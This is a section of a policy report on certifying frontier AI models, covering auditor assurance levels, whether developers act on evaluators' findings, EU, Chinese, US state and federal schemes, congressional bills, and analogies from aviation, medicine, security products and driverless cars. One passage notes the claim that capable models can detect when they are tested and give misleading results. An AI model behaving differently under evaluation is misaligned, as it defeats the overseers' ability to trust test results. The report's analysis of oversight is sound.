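### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale for how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. An unfavourable conclusion, such as that a company's safeguards are poor, can also have a high assurance level.

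The scale is meant to address a common mistake, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company and wrongly applies the conclusion to the whole. A developer's main product may be well protected while an internal model with wider permissions is not. The version auditors test may also have different filters or tools from the one customers use. Auditors at higher levels examine more of the company and accept fewer claims without checking them.

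| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can detect | What may still escape | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, usually for a few weeks, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that are hard to elicit; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
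| AAL-2, moderate | Months of partial access to the workings of key systems, with logs, safety cases and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models and safety decisions | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
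| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates come from January 2026, and those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

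The proposal describes AAL-4 as infeasible today because its auditors would have to assume that the company is trying to cheat. They could not rely on the company's records of which models it has trained, so they would need logging software mathematically proven to work correctly and hardware that can show what computations it has performed. They would also take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several independently chosen teams would do the work, probably with government involvement. The proposal compares this to verifying an arms-control treaty, and suggests that the United States and China might one day need such audits to trust an agreement on AI safety.

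METR's ten-day assessment of Mythos 5.1 was at best AAL-1, since it was shorter than the usual few weeks and relied heavily on what the company said. The embedded team has some of the access that AAL-2 calls for, such as internal information and contact with staff, but eight weeks is at the short end for an AAL-2 assessment, which takes months.

These levels also limit what evaluators could certify. In the proposal's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, auditors spent three weeks and found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In its AAL-2 example, auditors reproduced the company's own test results and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. An accredited body could certify the second conclusion, which is mostly about the company's conduct. To certify that the system is safe, the body would also need to know that the reproduced tests detect the danger.

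Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest a combined average of at least $400 million a year, enough for up to 400 AAL-2 audits at the lowest price. Finding 400 competent teams would be much harder. Some of the proposal's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other groups that might carry out such audits. They therefore have an interest in demand for audits, but they are also the people most likely to know what the work involves.

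### Do companies act on the findings?

A certifier also needs developers to fix the problems it finds. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, tried to trace what happened after outside evaluators reported problems. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer and involved what might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

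The researchers classed 179 of the findings as significant risks. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of these (86%). A response counted only if it was a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

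The 86% may include problems that companies fixed, so it does not estimate how many they ignored. Developers may fix a flaw quietly, especially if describing the repair would help attackers, or fix it without crediting whoever found it. The study would count both as no response. But a certifier could not count an undocumented repair as evidence of safety, and outsiders cannot tell it from neglect.

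The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. With such procedures, a certifier could set a deadline for fixing a fault, retest the system, and withhold the certificate until it passed.

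## What do today's laws and schemes certify?

Governments and companies have begun to turn outside testing into formal procedures. None of the main laws in force in December 2026 requires anyone to certify that a frontier model is safe. Most check whether a developer has written and followed a procedure. In China, a public launch does depend on test results, but the tests mostly concern forbidden content. Two proposals in the US Congress would make release depend on tests for severe dangers, but neither is law.

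### Europe's CE mark

The EU's AI Act has the most complete system of conformity assessment. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring, lending, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider must show that the system meets several requirements, including those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most uses the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, that is a declaration, not a certification. Some biometric systems and many regulated products need a check by a "notified body", a certifier authorised by a national government. Its certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and a substantial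 change requires a new assessment.

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. A declaration of conformity therefore implies that someone, usually the company selling the product, considers it safe enough for its intended purpose. The company also chooses the metrics unless a standard sets them.

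The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for the standards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers have since backed new dates of December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Until the standards exist, providers and notified bodies have to work out from the text of the law alone how accurate or robust a system must be.

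The Act treats a frontier model as a "general-purpose AI model", not usually as a high-risk system, and sets separate duties for its developer. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate such a model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties involve no conformity assessment, CE mark or advance approval. If a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, the conformity assessment covers the hiring tool.

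Developers can sign the Act's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Under the Code, a developer decides for itself before release whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and sends its reasons to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules, including by evaluating models itself and having them restricted or recalled. It does not issue any document for a model that does well.

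### China's question banks

China has the clearest pass marks of any scheme. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The national cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in February 2024. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025.

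The 2024 document requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. The company or a firm it hires runs the tests, and officials review the results before they accept the filing.

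Approval here does depend on evaluation results, and the numerical requirements are public in advance. But most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. Under the 2024 document, providers should also pay attention to dangers such as self-replication and help with weapons, but the numerical tests don't cover these. The pass mark would be too lenient for them anyway, since a service can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass. The company also builds the question bank, so it could train its model on the questions. An accepted filing shows that the regulator has allowed the service to launch, but it provides very little evidence about catastrophic risk.

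### A certificate for management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is probably the best-known standard under which a company can get an AI certificate. The certifier examines the company's management system, which includes its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal reviews. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and explains which of the standard's suggested controls it uses. By issuing the certificate, the certifier attests that this system meets the standard within a stated scope. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

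Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate shows that the developer has a system for managing AI risk, but not whether a particular model, such as Claude Mythos 5, is safe.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly require disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

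*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves it to them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies powers to verify their claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed.

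Neither state approves models, so the only safety claims a customer can rely on are the developer's own. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly relied on a respectable test would probably be protected even if the test had missed the danger.

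### Illinois adds an auditor

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, while California and New York do not. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

The wording of Illinois's law suggests that the auditor checks the company's conduct rather than the model. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls for compliance, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied". Crowell & Moring's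 *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* instead describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds like an assessment of the model.

The rules for auditors are fairly strict:

- The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains.
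- The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini.
- The auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, Skadden notes, although no accepted standard for AI audits exists yet.
- The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring.

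These rules remove some of the conflicts of interest in today's voluntary arrangements. Their weak point is the framework, because the developer writes it. The law lists topics the framework must address, including risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity and the internal use of models, according to the bill summary on the legislative tracker LegiScan (*IL SB0315*, 2026). But a developer can address every topic and set an undemanding standard for each. Stelling and colleagues gave most companies' frameworks low scores, and an auditor could truthfully report that a company had fully complied with a weak one.

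### Federal practice since June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order has national security agencies build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and lets developers ask whether an unreleased model qualifies as a "covered frontier model". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

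If a model qualifies, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the first release to "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE, which don't depend on developers' money, act as outside assessors and that the agencies make the final decision.

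The designation means that a model has strong cyber abilities, so it is more like a warning than a safety certificate. A model without it has only scored below a secret threshold for one type of risk.

In practice the process has been less voluntary than the order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold and was apparently prompted by a jailbreak report. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*,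 2026).

Lawfare and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both conclude that this amounts to licensing. That seems right about the government's power, since it decided who could use these models and when. But a company applying for an ordinary licence can find out the requirements, whereas the administration reportedly finished its framework for covered models in early August and declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a released model passed a test, satisfied an official or met no objection.

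The White House also has a voluntary accord, dating from 29 September, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The government announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

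It is harder to determine whether a company's controls work than whether the company follows them, and an auditor who could do so would be close to making a claim about safety. The timetable doesn't suggest that auditors will be able to do this soon. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be hired before the standards are in place, and they have no deadline for finishing their work.

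### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI in Congress as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July separates two questions that Illinois combines. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, licensed verification organisations would assess whether a very large developer's framework, if properly followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. A separate auditor would certify that the company follows it. Passing both checks would provide more assurance than passing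 an Illinois audit, because a company couldn't pass by following a weak framework. But to judge a framework adequate, a verifier has to believe that the framework's tests would detect catastrophic risks.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique of the July bill, notes that the Commerce Secretary could also order developers to suspend a model, even one used only inside the company. The July bill would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. In December Trahan revised the bill, which now has no binding federal safety standards and does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte, a Republican, is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

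Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would carry out the assessments, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The Act would at least put the power to approve models into statute.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the only one with a Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, internal or external. Almost no other scheme checks a model before its developer starts using it. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed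 unacceptably dangerous.

Parts of SAFE AI don't depend on evaluations. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and this liability could apply whether or not a test had predicted those actions. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say the oversight power could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

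Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Certification would matter little under such a rule, because unless the government won in court, a developer could release a model that no evaluator had endorsed.

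### Hassabis's standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body to test frontier models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report from September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. In October Hassabis called for a certification process.

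FINRA is a more useful precedent for independent oversight than for certification. It writes rules for brokers, examines them and can punish them, and an AI body would need the same powers. But FINRA doesn't certify that the investments brokers sell are safe. A similar AI body could supervise developers quite well without ever certifying that a model is safe.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She also wants measurement standards, a duty to fix deficiencies and a clear division of responsibilities. Elon Musk has suggested instead that American and Chinese companies test one another's models. Rivals would have the skill and a motive to find faults, but they have too much at stake to serve as certifiers.

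### Does any scheme vouch for a frontier model?

The table compares the schemes. The entries for the three proposals in Congress describe the December 2026 versions, except the FRONTIER entry, which describes the July version.

| Scheme | What is examined | Evidence | Who decides | What the result asserts | Does approval depend on evaluation results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (delayed) | A product for a stated use | Technical file, tests against metrics set in advance | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | The product meets the Act's requirements | Yes, usually as judged by the provider |
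| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | How the developer handles systemic risk | Evaluations, risk assessments, incident reports | The developer; the AI Office can intervene | No certificate | No advance approval |
| China's security assessment | A public AI service | Answers to question banks, among other checks | The internet regulator | The service may launch | Yes, mainly on content |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management system | Policies, records, internal reviews | A certification body | The system meets the standard | No |
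| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | The developer's framework and reports | Documents the developer writes | Nobody approves; the state can penalise violations | Only the developer's own claims | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Compliance with the framework rules | Unredacted documents and other company material | A hired, independent auditor | The developer did or did not substantially comply | No |
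| Executive Order 14409 | A model's cyber abilities | A classified benchmark | The NSA's director | The model is or is not a "covered frontier model" | Formally no; in practice the criteria are secret |
| White House accord | Internal controls | Not specified | A hired auditor and a board committee | Whether the controls work | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A framework, and compliance with it | Reviews by licensed verifiers and an auditor | The verifiers and auditor; Commerce can block a model | The framework is adequate and the company follows it | Only if Commerce steps in |
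| MONITOR Act (proposed) | A model before release | Assessment by independent verifiers | The new regulator | The model may be released | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A model before internal or external use | Tests by embedded government evaluators | The Commerce Department | The model meets government safety standards | Yes |

Nearly every result from the schemes already operating describes the developer. China's filing covers an AI service, but mostly how it answers sensitive questions. The federal designation applies to a model, but identifies it as needing attention. Once the EU's high-risk rules take effect, its declaration will cover products for particular uses, but rarely a frontier model itself. None of these schemes can give a customer independent assurance that a frontier model is safe with respect to biological weapons.

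SAFE AI comes closest to offering a safety certification, because a model would have to meet a safety standard before anyone used it. In ISO/IEC's terms, the result might still be an approval and not a certification, but customers would hardly notice the difference, since they would see that the government had tested the model and allowed its use.

Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the power to order an emergency halt would come almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call this a very long wait given the pace of AI. That is true for public safety, but 18 months may be too short to write the standards. The EU gave its standards bodies longer for products with much narrower uses, and they missed the deadline. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that evaluations which reliably measure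 what assessors want are still "notoriously difficult" to build.

If MONITOR or SAFE AI took effect before such tests existed, officials would have to refuse most models, approve them on weak evidence, or approve any model once its developer had completed the required tests. The last option would probably be the easiest to defend in court, but it would be another case of certifying that a developer had followed a procedure.

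## Could a narrower certificate be justified now?

Aviation authorities certified aircraft that depend on software before anyone could prove the software safe. The guidelines they use, DO-178, first appeared in 1982, eleven years before Butler and Finelli showed that no practical amount of testing could confirm the failure rates the authorities wanted. Regulators of medicines, security products and driverless cars also approve products on incomplete evidence. They limit the claims they make in an approval and add protections that don't depend on pre-release testing.

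The argument for issuing a narrower AI certificate now is that companies, hospitals and governments are already buying AI systems. Without a certificate, most of them still buy and rely on the developer's word. A narrower certificate would give them a modest claim that an outsider had checked. Certifiers would also learn from their mistakes, which they can't do while they wait for the science to be finished.

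### Aircraft software: certifying the work

Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the authorities certify a whole aircraft or engine, never its software alone. The maker first works out what would happen if each function failed. The limit of one in a billion flying hours applies to failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. One derivation of it assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in all. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, and the fleet should expect none in its lifetime, the chance of each failure can be at most one in a billion per hour.

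The software guidelines don't require anyone to measure that rate. DO-178B, the 1992 version, lists 66 objectives for planning, documenting, reviewing and testing a program. Software that could cause a catastrophe has to meet all 66, and software at the next three, less severe levels has to meet 65, 57 and 28. People independent of the development team must carry out some of the work. The objectives are meant to show that the program does what its written requirements specify.

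Rushby describes one explanation for why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate, which is that the evidence supports a stronger claim, that the program contains no dangerous fault at all. A program without faults never fails, however long it runs, so the chance that a program will ever fail is no greater than the chance that it contains a fault. Careful work can make the chance of a fault small without billions of hours of testing.

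This argument doesn't work for language models. Their developers don't write requirements for every behaviour, and the failure rates they publish show that they know the models have faults. A certificate of careful development would therefore show that a developer had been careful, but not that dangerous failures were rare. The argument does work for the ordinary software around a model, such as access controls, logs and network settings. The misconfigured internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests was a fault in this kind of software, and an aviation-style review could well have caught it.

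Rushby thinks the guidelines work partly for reasons outside them. Investigators study every accident, and the lessons go into later standards. Passenger aircraft are much alike, and new generations arrive 10 or 20 years apart, so a slow committee can keep up. The few companies that make aircraft systems have long experience and a culture of safety. AI has some experienced developers, but it changes faster. Even in aviation, guidelines for machine learning have taken years to write. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a joint committee that began in 2019 and was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which came out that month, still listed the standard as under development.

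Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing their noses down. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe, and checking a program against its requirements can't catch that kind of error.

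### Medicines: a stated use, then surveillance

A regulator approves a medicine for a particular disease, dose and group of patients. The company usually tests it first on a small number of people, then in larger randomised trials against a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator weighs benefit against harm, so it can accept side effects in a cancer drug that it would reject in a headache pill.

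Drug trials miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the reaction could still affect one patient in 1,000. Companies therefore have to report bad reactions after approval, and the regulator can add warnings or remove the drug. Vioxx, a painkiller, went on sale in the United States in 1999. Millions of people had taken it by 2004, when Merck withdrew it after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

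An AI product with a stated use could follow the same route. Researchers can run a randomised trial of an AI tutor or a diagnostic tool and measure its effect on pupils or patients. *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a July 2026 paper from the Digital Trust Council, bases its proposal for AI on medicine's ranking of evidence, which runs from expert opinion up to randomised trials and systematic reviews. The council wants certificates with several grades, so that developers have a reason to collect better evidence, but it doesn't want every AI system to go through a clinical trial.

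The comparison is weaker for general-purpose models. A pill has the same contents in the pharmacy as in the trial, and a doctor usually decides who gets it, whereas a chatbot changes every few months and anyone can ask it anything. Surveillance is weaker too. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that the United States has no general requirement for companies to monitor the AI systems they deploy. Regulators can also learn only from harms that society can survive a few times, which include bad medical advice from a chatbot but not an engineered epidemic.

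### Security products: a written list of threats

Firewalls and smart cards, unlike medicines, have to withstand adversaries. Their makers can have them certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard built around a document called a protection profile. The profile sets out what needs protecting in one class of product, from which threats, and under what assumptions about the product's surroundings. The maker then writes a "security target", which identifies the product's exact version and configuration and explains how it counters the threats. A licensed laboratory checks this, and a national body issues the certificate. The certificate also carries a level from 1 to 7, which describes how deeply the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is.

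AI certifiers could borrow this format almost unchanged. A profile for biological misuse might describe the attacker as a novice with an ordinary customer account and 100 hours to work. It would assume that the developer has kept the weights secret, and would list the kinds of help the safeguards must block. If someone stole the weights, that assumption would fail and the certificate would clearly no longer apply. The profile would also resolve most of the ambiguity in a phrase like "safe with respect to biological weapons".

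The AI field lacks the experience that would make such a profile trustworthy. Rushby's *Scientific Certification* groups the Common Criteria with DO-178B as standards that prescribe methods and documents and only imply that following them achieves the goal. Rushby thinks they work well in fields that change slowly, because they can record lessons already learned, but are less suitable for new kinds of problem. Jailbreaks are a new kind of problem, and a profile written today would list the known ones while attackers looked for others.

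### Driverless cars: a permit that can shrink

California's permits for driverless cars are the most recent of these approvals and the closest to AI. Each permit applies within an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the maker has designed the car to drive itself, such as area, road type, speed and weather. Under draft rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2025), makers would also certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside those conditions.

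A domain can be very wide. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers every speed limit, all hours, rain, fog, and roads from driveways to freeways. The main limits are a map and a ban on driverless operation in widespread snow or ice.

California requires only modest testing for a permit. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company has to drive a car 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to carry the public. It must also submit a safety case. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that crashes happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. We would learn almost nothing from this about deaths, which are thousands of times rarer. The state relies mainly on what it can do after it grants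 the permit.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has more options than it used to. When cars from the company Cruise blocked emergency vehicles in 2023, the department could only suspend or revoke the permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Two months later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the department took the permit away after claims that Cruise had stopped its video of the crash before the dragging. Since April 2026 the department has also been able to restrict a company's fleet, area, road types, weather conditions or hours.

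The California DMV used the new power in November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In the same period, another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. From 11 November, the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five US areas where it had allowed it (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

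This is a good argument for narrow permits. The restriction took six days, and Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where its record is strong. Waymo's published safety comparison leaves out freeways, so the failure came in the part of the permit with the least public evidence. But it was the second failure, after Waymo cars entered construction zones in May and the corrections that followed didn't work.

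An AI regulator could restrict a hosted model just as quickly, by ordering the developer to block a subject, remove a tool or limit access to vetted customers. It would be harder to detect when the model was being used outside those limits. A car's map shows whether it is on a freeway, but a classifier can only estimate whether a conversation is about making a weapon, and attackers try to fool it. Failures would also be harder to discover, because someone who gets dangerous help from a chatbot will keep quiet about it, whereas Waymo's mistakes happened in public, in front of road crews and police. A regulator could not enforce new limits on a model whose weights were already on the internet.

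### What an AI certifier could sign today

The narrowest option is a certificate for one risk, one configuration and one period. Resistance to misuse is probably the best subject for it, because the certifier only has to find out whether attackers of a stated kind get past the safeguards in a stated time, not find the limit of the model's abilities. If 59 experts working separately each attacked for 100 hours and all failed, the certifier could say with 95% confidence that such attackers would succeed at most 5% of the time. This would take 5,900 hours, or about three years of one person's work, which a leading developer could easily afford.

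Keeping the certificate true is harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that every finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Automated monitoring would track changes in the model's settings and behaviour, a new release or serious incident would trigger a review, and auditors would return periodically to examine slower-moving matters such as the company's safety culture. With those conditions, a certificate of this kind seems justified now, though it would certify little.

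A certificate of process would state that the developer did the work it had promised. Auditors can check this today, and most existing AI schemes already certify something similar. In aviation, decades of flying have linked the process to safety. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI developers who follow a good process release safer models, though it would be surprising if they didn't. The paperwork can also be poor. Rushby reports that after a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

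The Digital Trust Council wants a certificate based on how a system affects people in real use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing schemes, including the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it is supposed to serve. In their proposal, a basic grade would rest on evidence that responsible developers already collect, and higher grades would require proof of benefit. They model this on LEED, a rating for green buildings that has four grades and doesn't require perfection on every point.

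### Careful and careless developers

Papakonstantinou and colleagues' main argument is that buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one that uses the same marketing language, so they discount everyone's claims and the careful developer can't recover its costs. The economist George Akerlof called this a "market for lemons" in 1970, after the slang for bad used cars. In a survey the paper cites, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. Publishing more information doesn't solve the problem, because a developer that lists its weaknesses helps its competitors and anyone who wants to sue it, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids both risks.

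A sufficiently accurate certificate could make it profitable for developers to be careful. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, that being careful costs $30, and that buyers would pay $100 for a careful developer's product and $60 for a careless one's. Buyers who can't tell them apart pay $80 for either, so careful developers earn $30 less than careless ones. A perfect certificate would let careful developers charge $40 more than careless ones, which is more than the $30 they spend on being careful.

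Now suppose that careless developers also get the certificate with probability *q*. A certified product is then worth less to buyers, and some careless developers get the higher price. The careful developer's average advantage falls to

$40 × (1 − *q*) / (1 + *q*).

This exceeds the $30 cost only if *q* is below one in seven. The figures are invented, but in general a certificate gives developers a reason to be careful only if careless developers usually fail. Nobody has measured how often they would fail today's evaluations.

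Papakonstantinou and colleagues don't really address this. In response to the objection that certification isn't feasible, they note that leading developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers would only have to standardise and verify. But they also argue that capable models can detect tests and that results may be "directionally misleading". Standardising such results would make them easier to compare but no more accurate.

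The outcome-based certificate suits products whose effects are frequent and measurable, such as an AI tutor. It can't cover catastrophic misuse, because a catastrophe would have to happen before the outcome could be measured. Buyers might not care about the certificate either. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who admit that many buyers choose on price, speed or brand, want certificates written into procurement rules and insurance pricing. They cite SOC 2, a voluntary standard for protecting customers' data that became almost compulsory because business customers asked for it.

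### How certificates go wrong

A weak certificate can be worse than none. The economist Benjamin Edelman studied TRUSTe, a company that sold websites a seal for good privacy practices, and found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. TRUSTe checked little, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. An AI certificate that was easy to get could likewise attract untrustworthy developers.

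People also read narrow approvals broadly. Windows 2000 earned a Common Criteria certificate at level 4 in 2002, which sounds impressive. But its protection profile assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and covered only accidental or casual attempts to break in, so the certificate wasn't evidence that Windows could resist a determined attacker on the internet. In medicine, David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford estimated that 21% of American use of common drugs in 2001 was for purposes the regulator hadn't approved, and that most of this use had little or no scientific support. If trained doctors prescribe outside the approved uses that often, customers will probably also stretch an AI certificate that covers only novices and biology.

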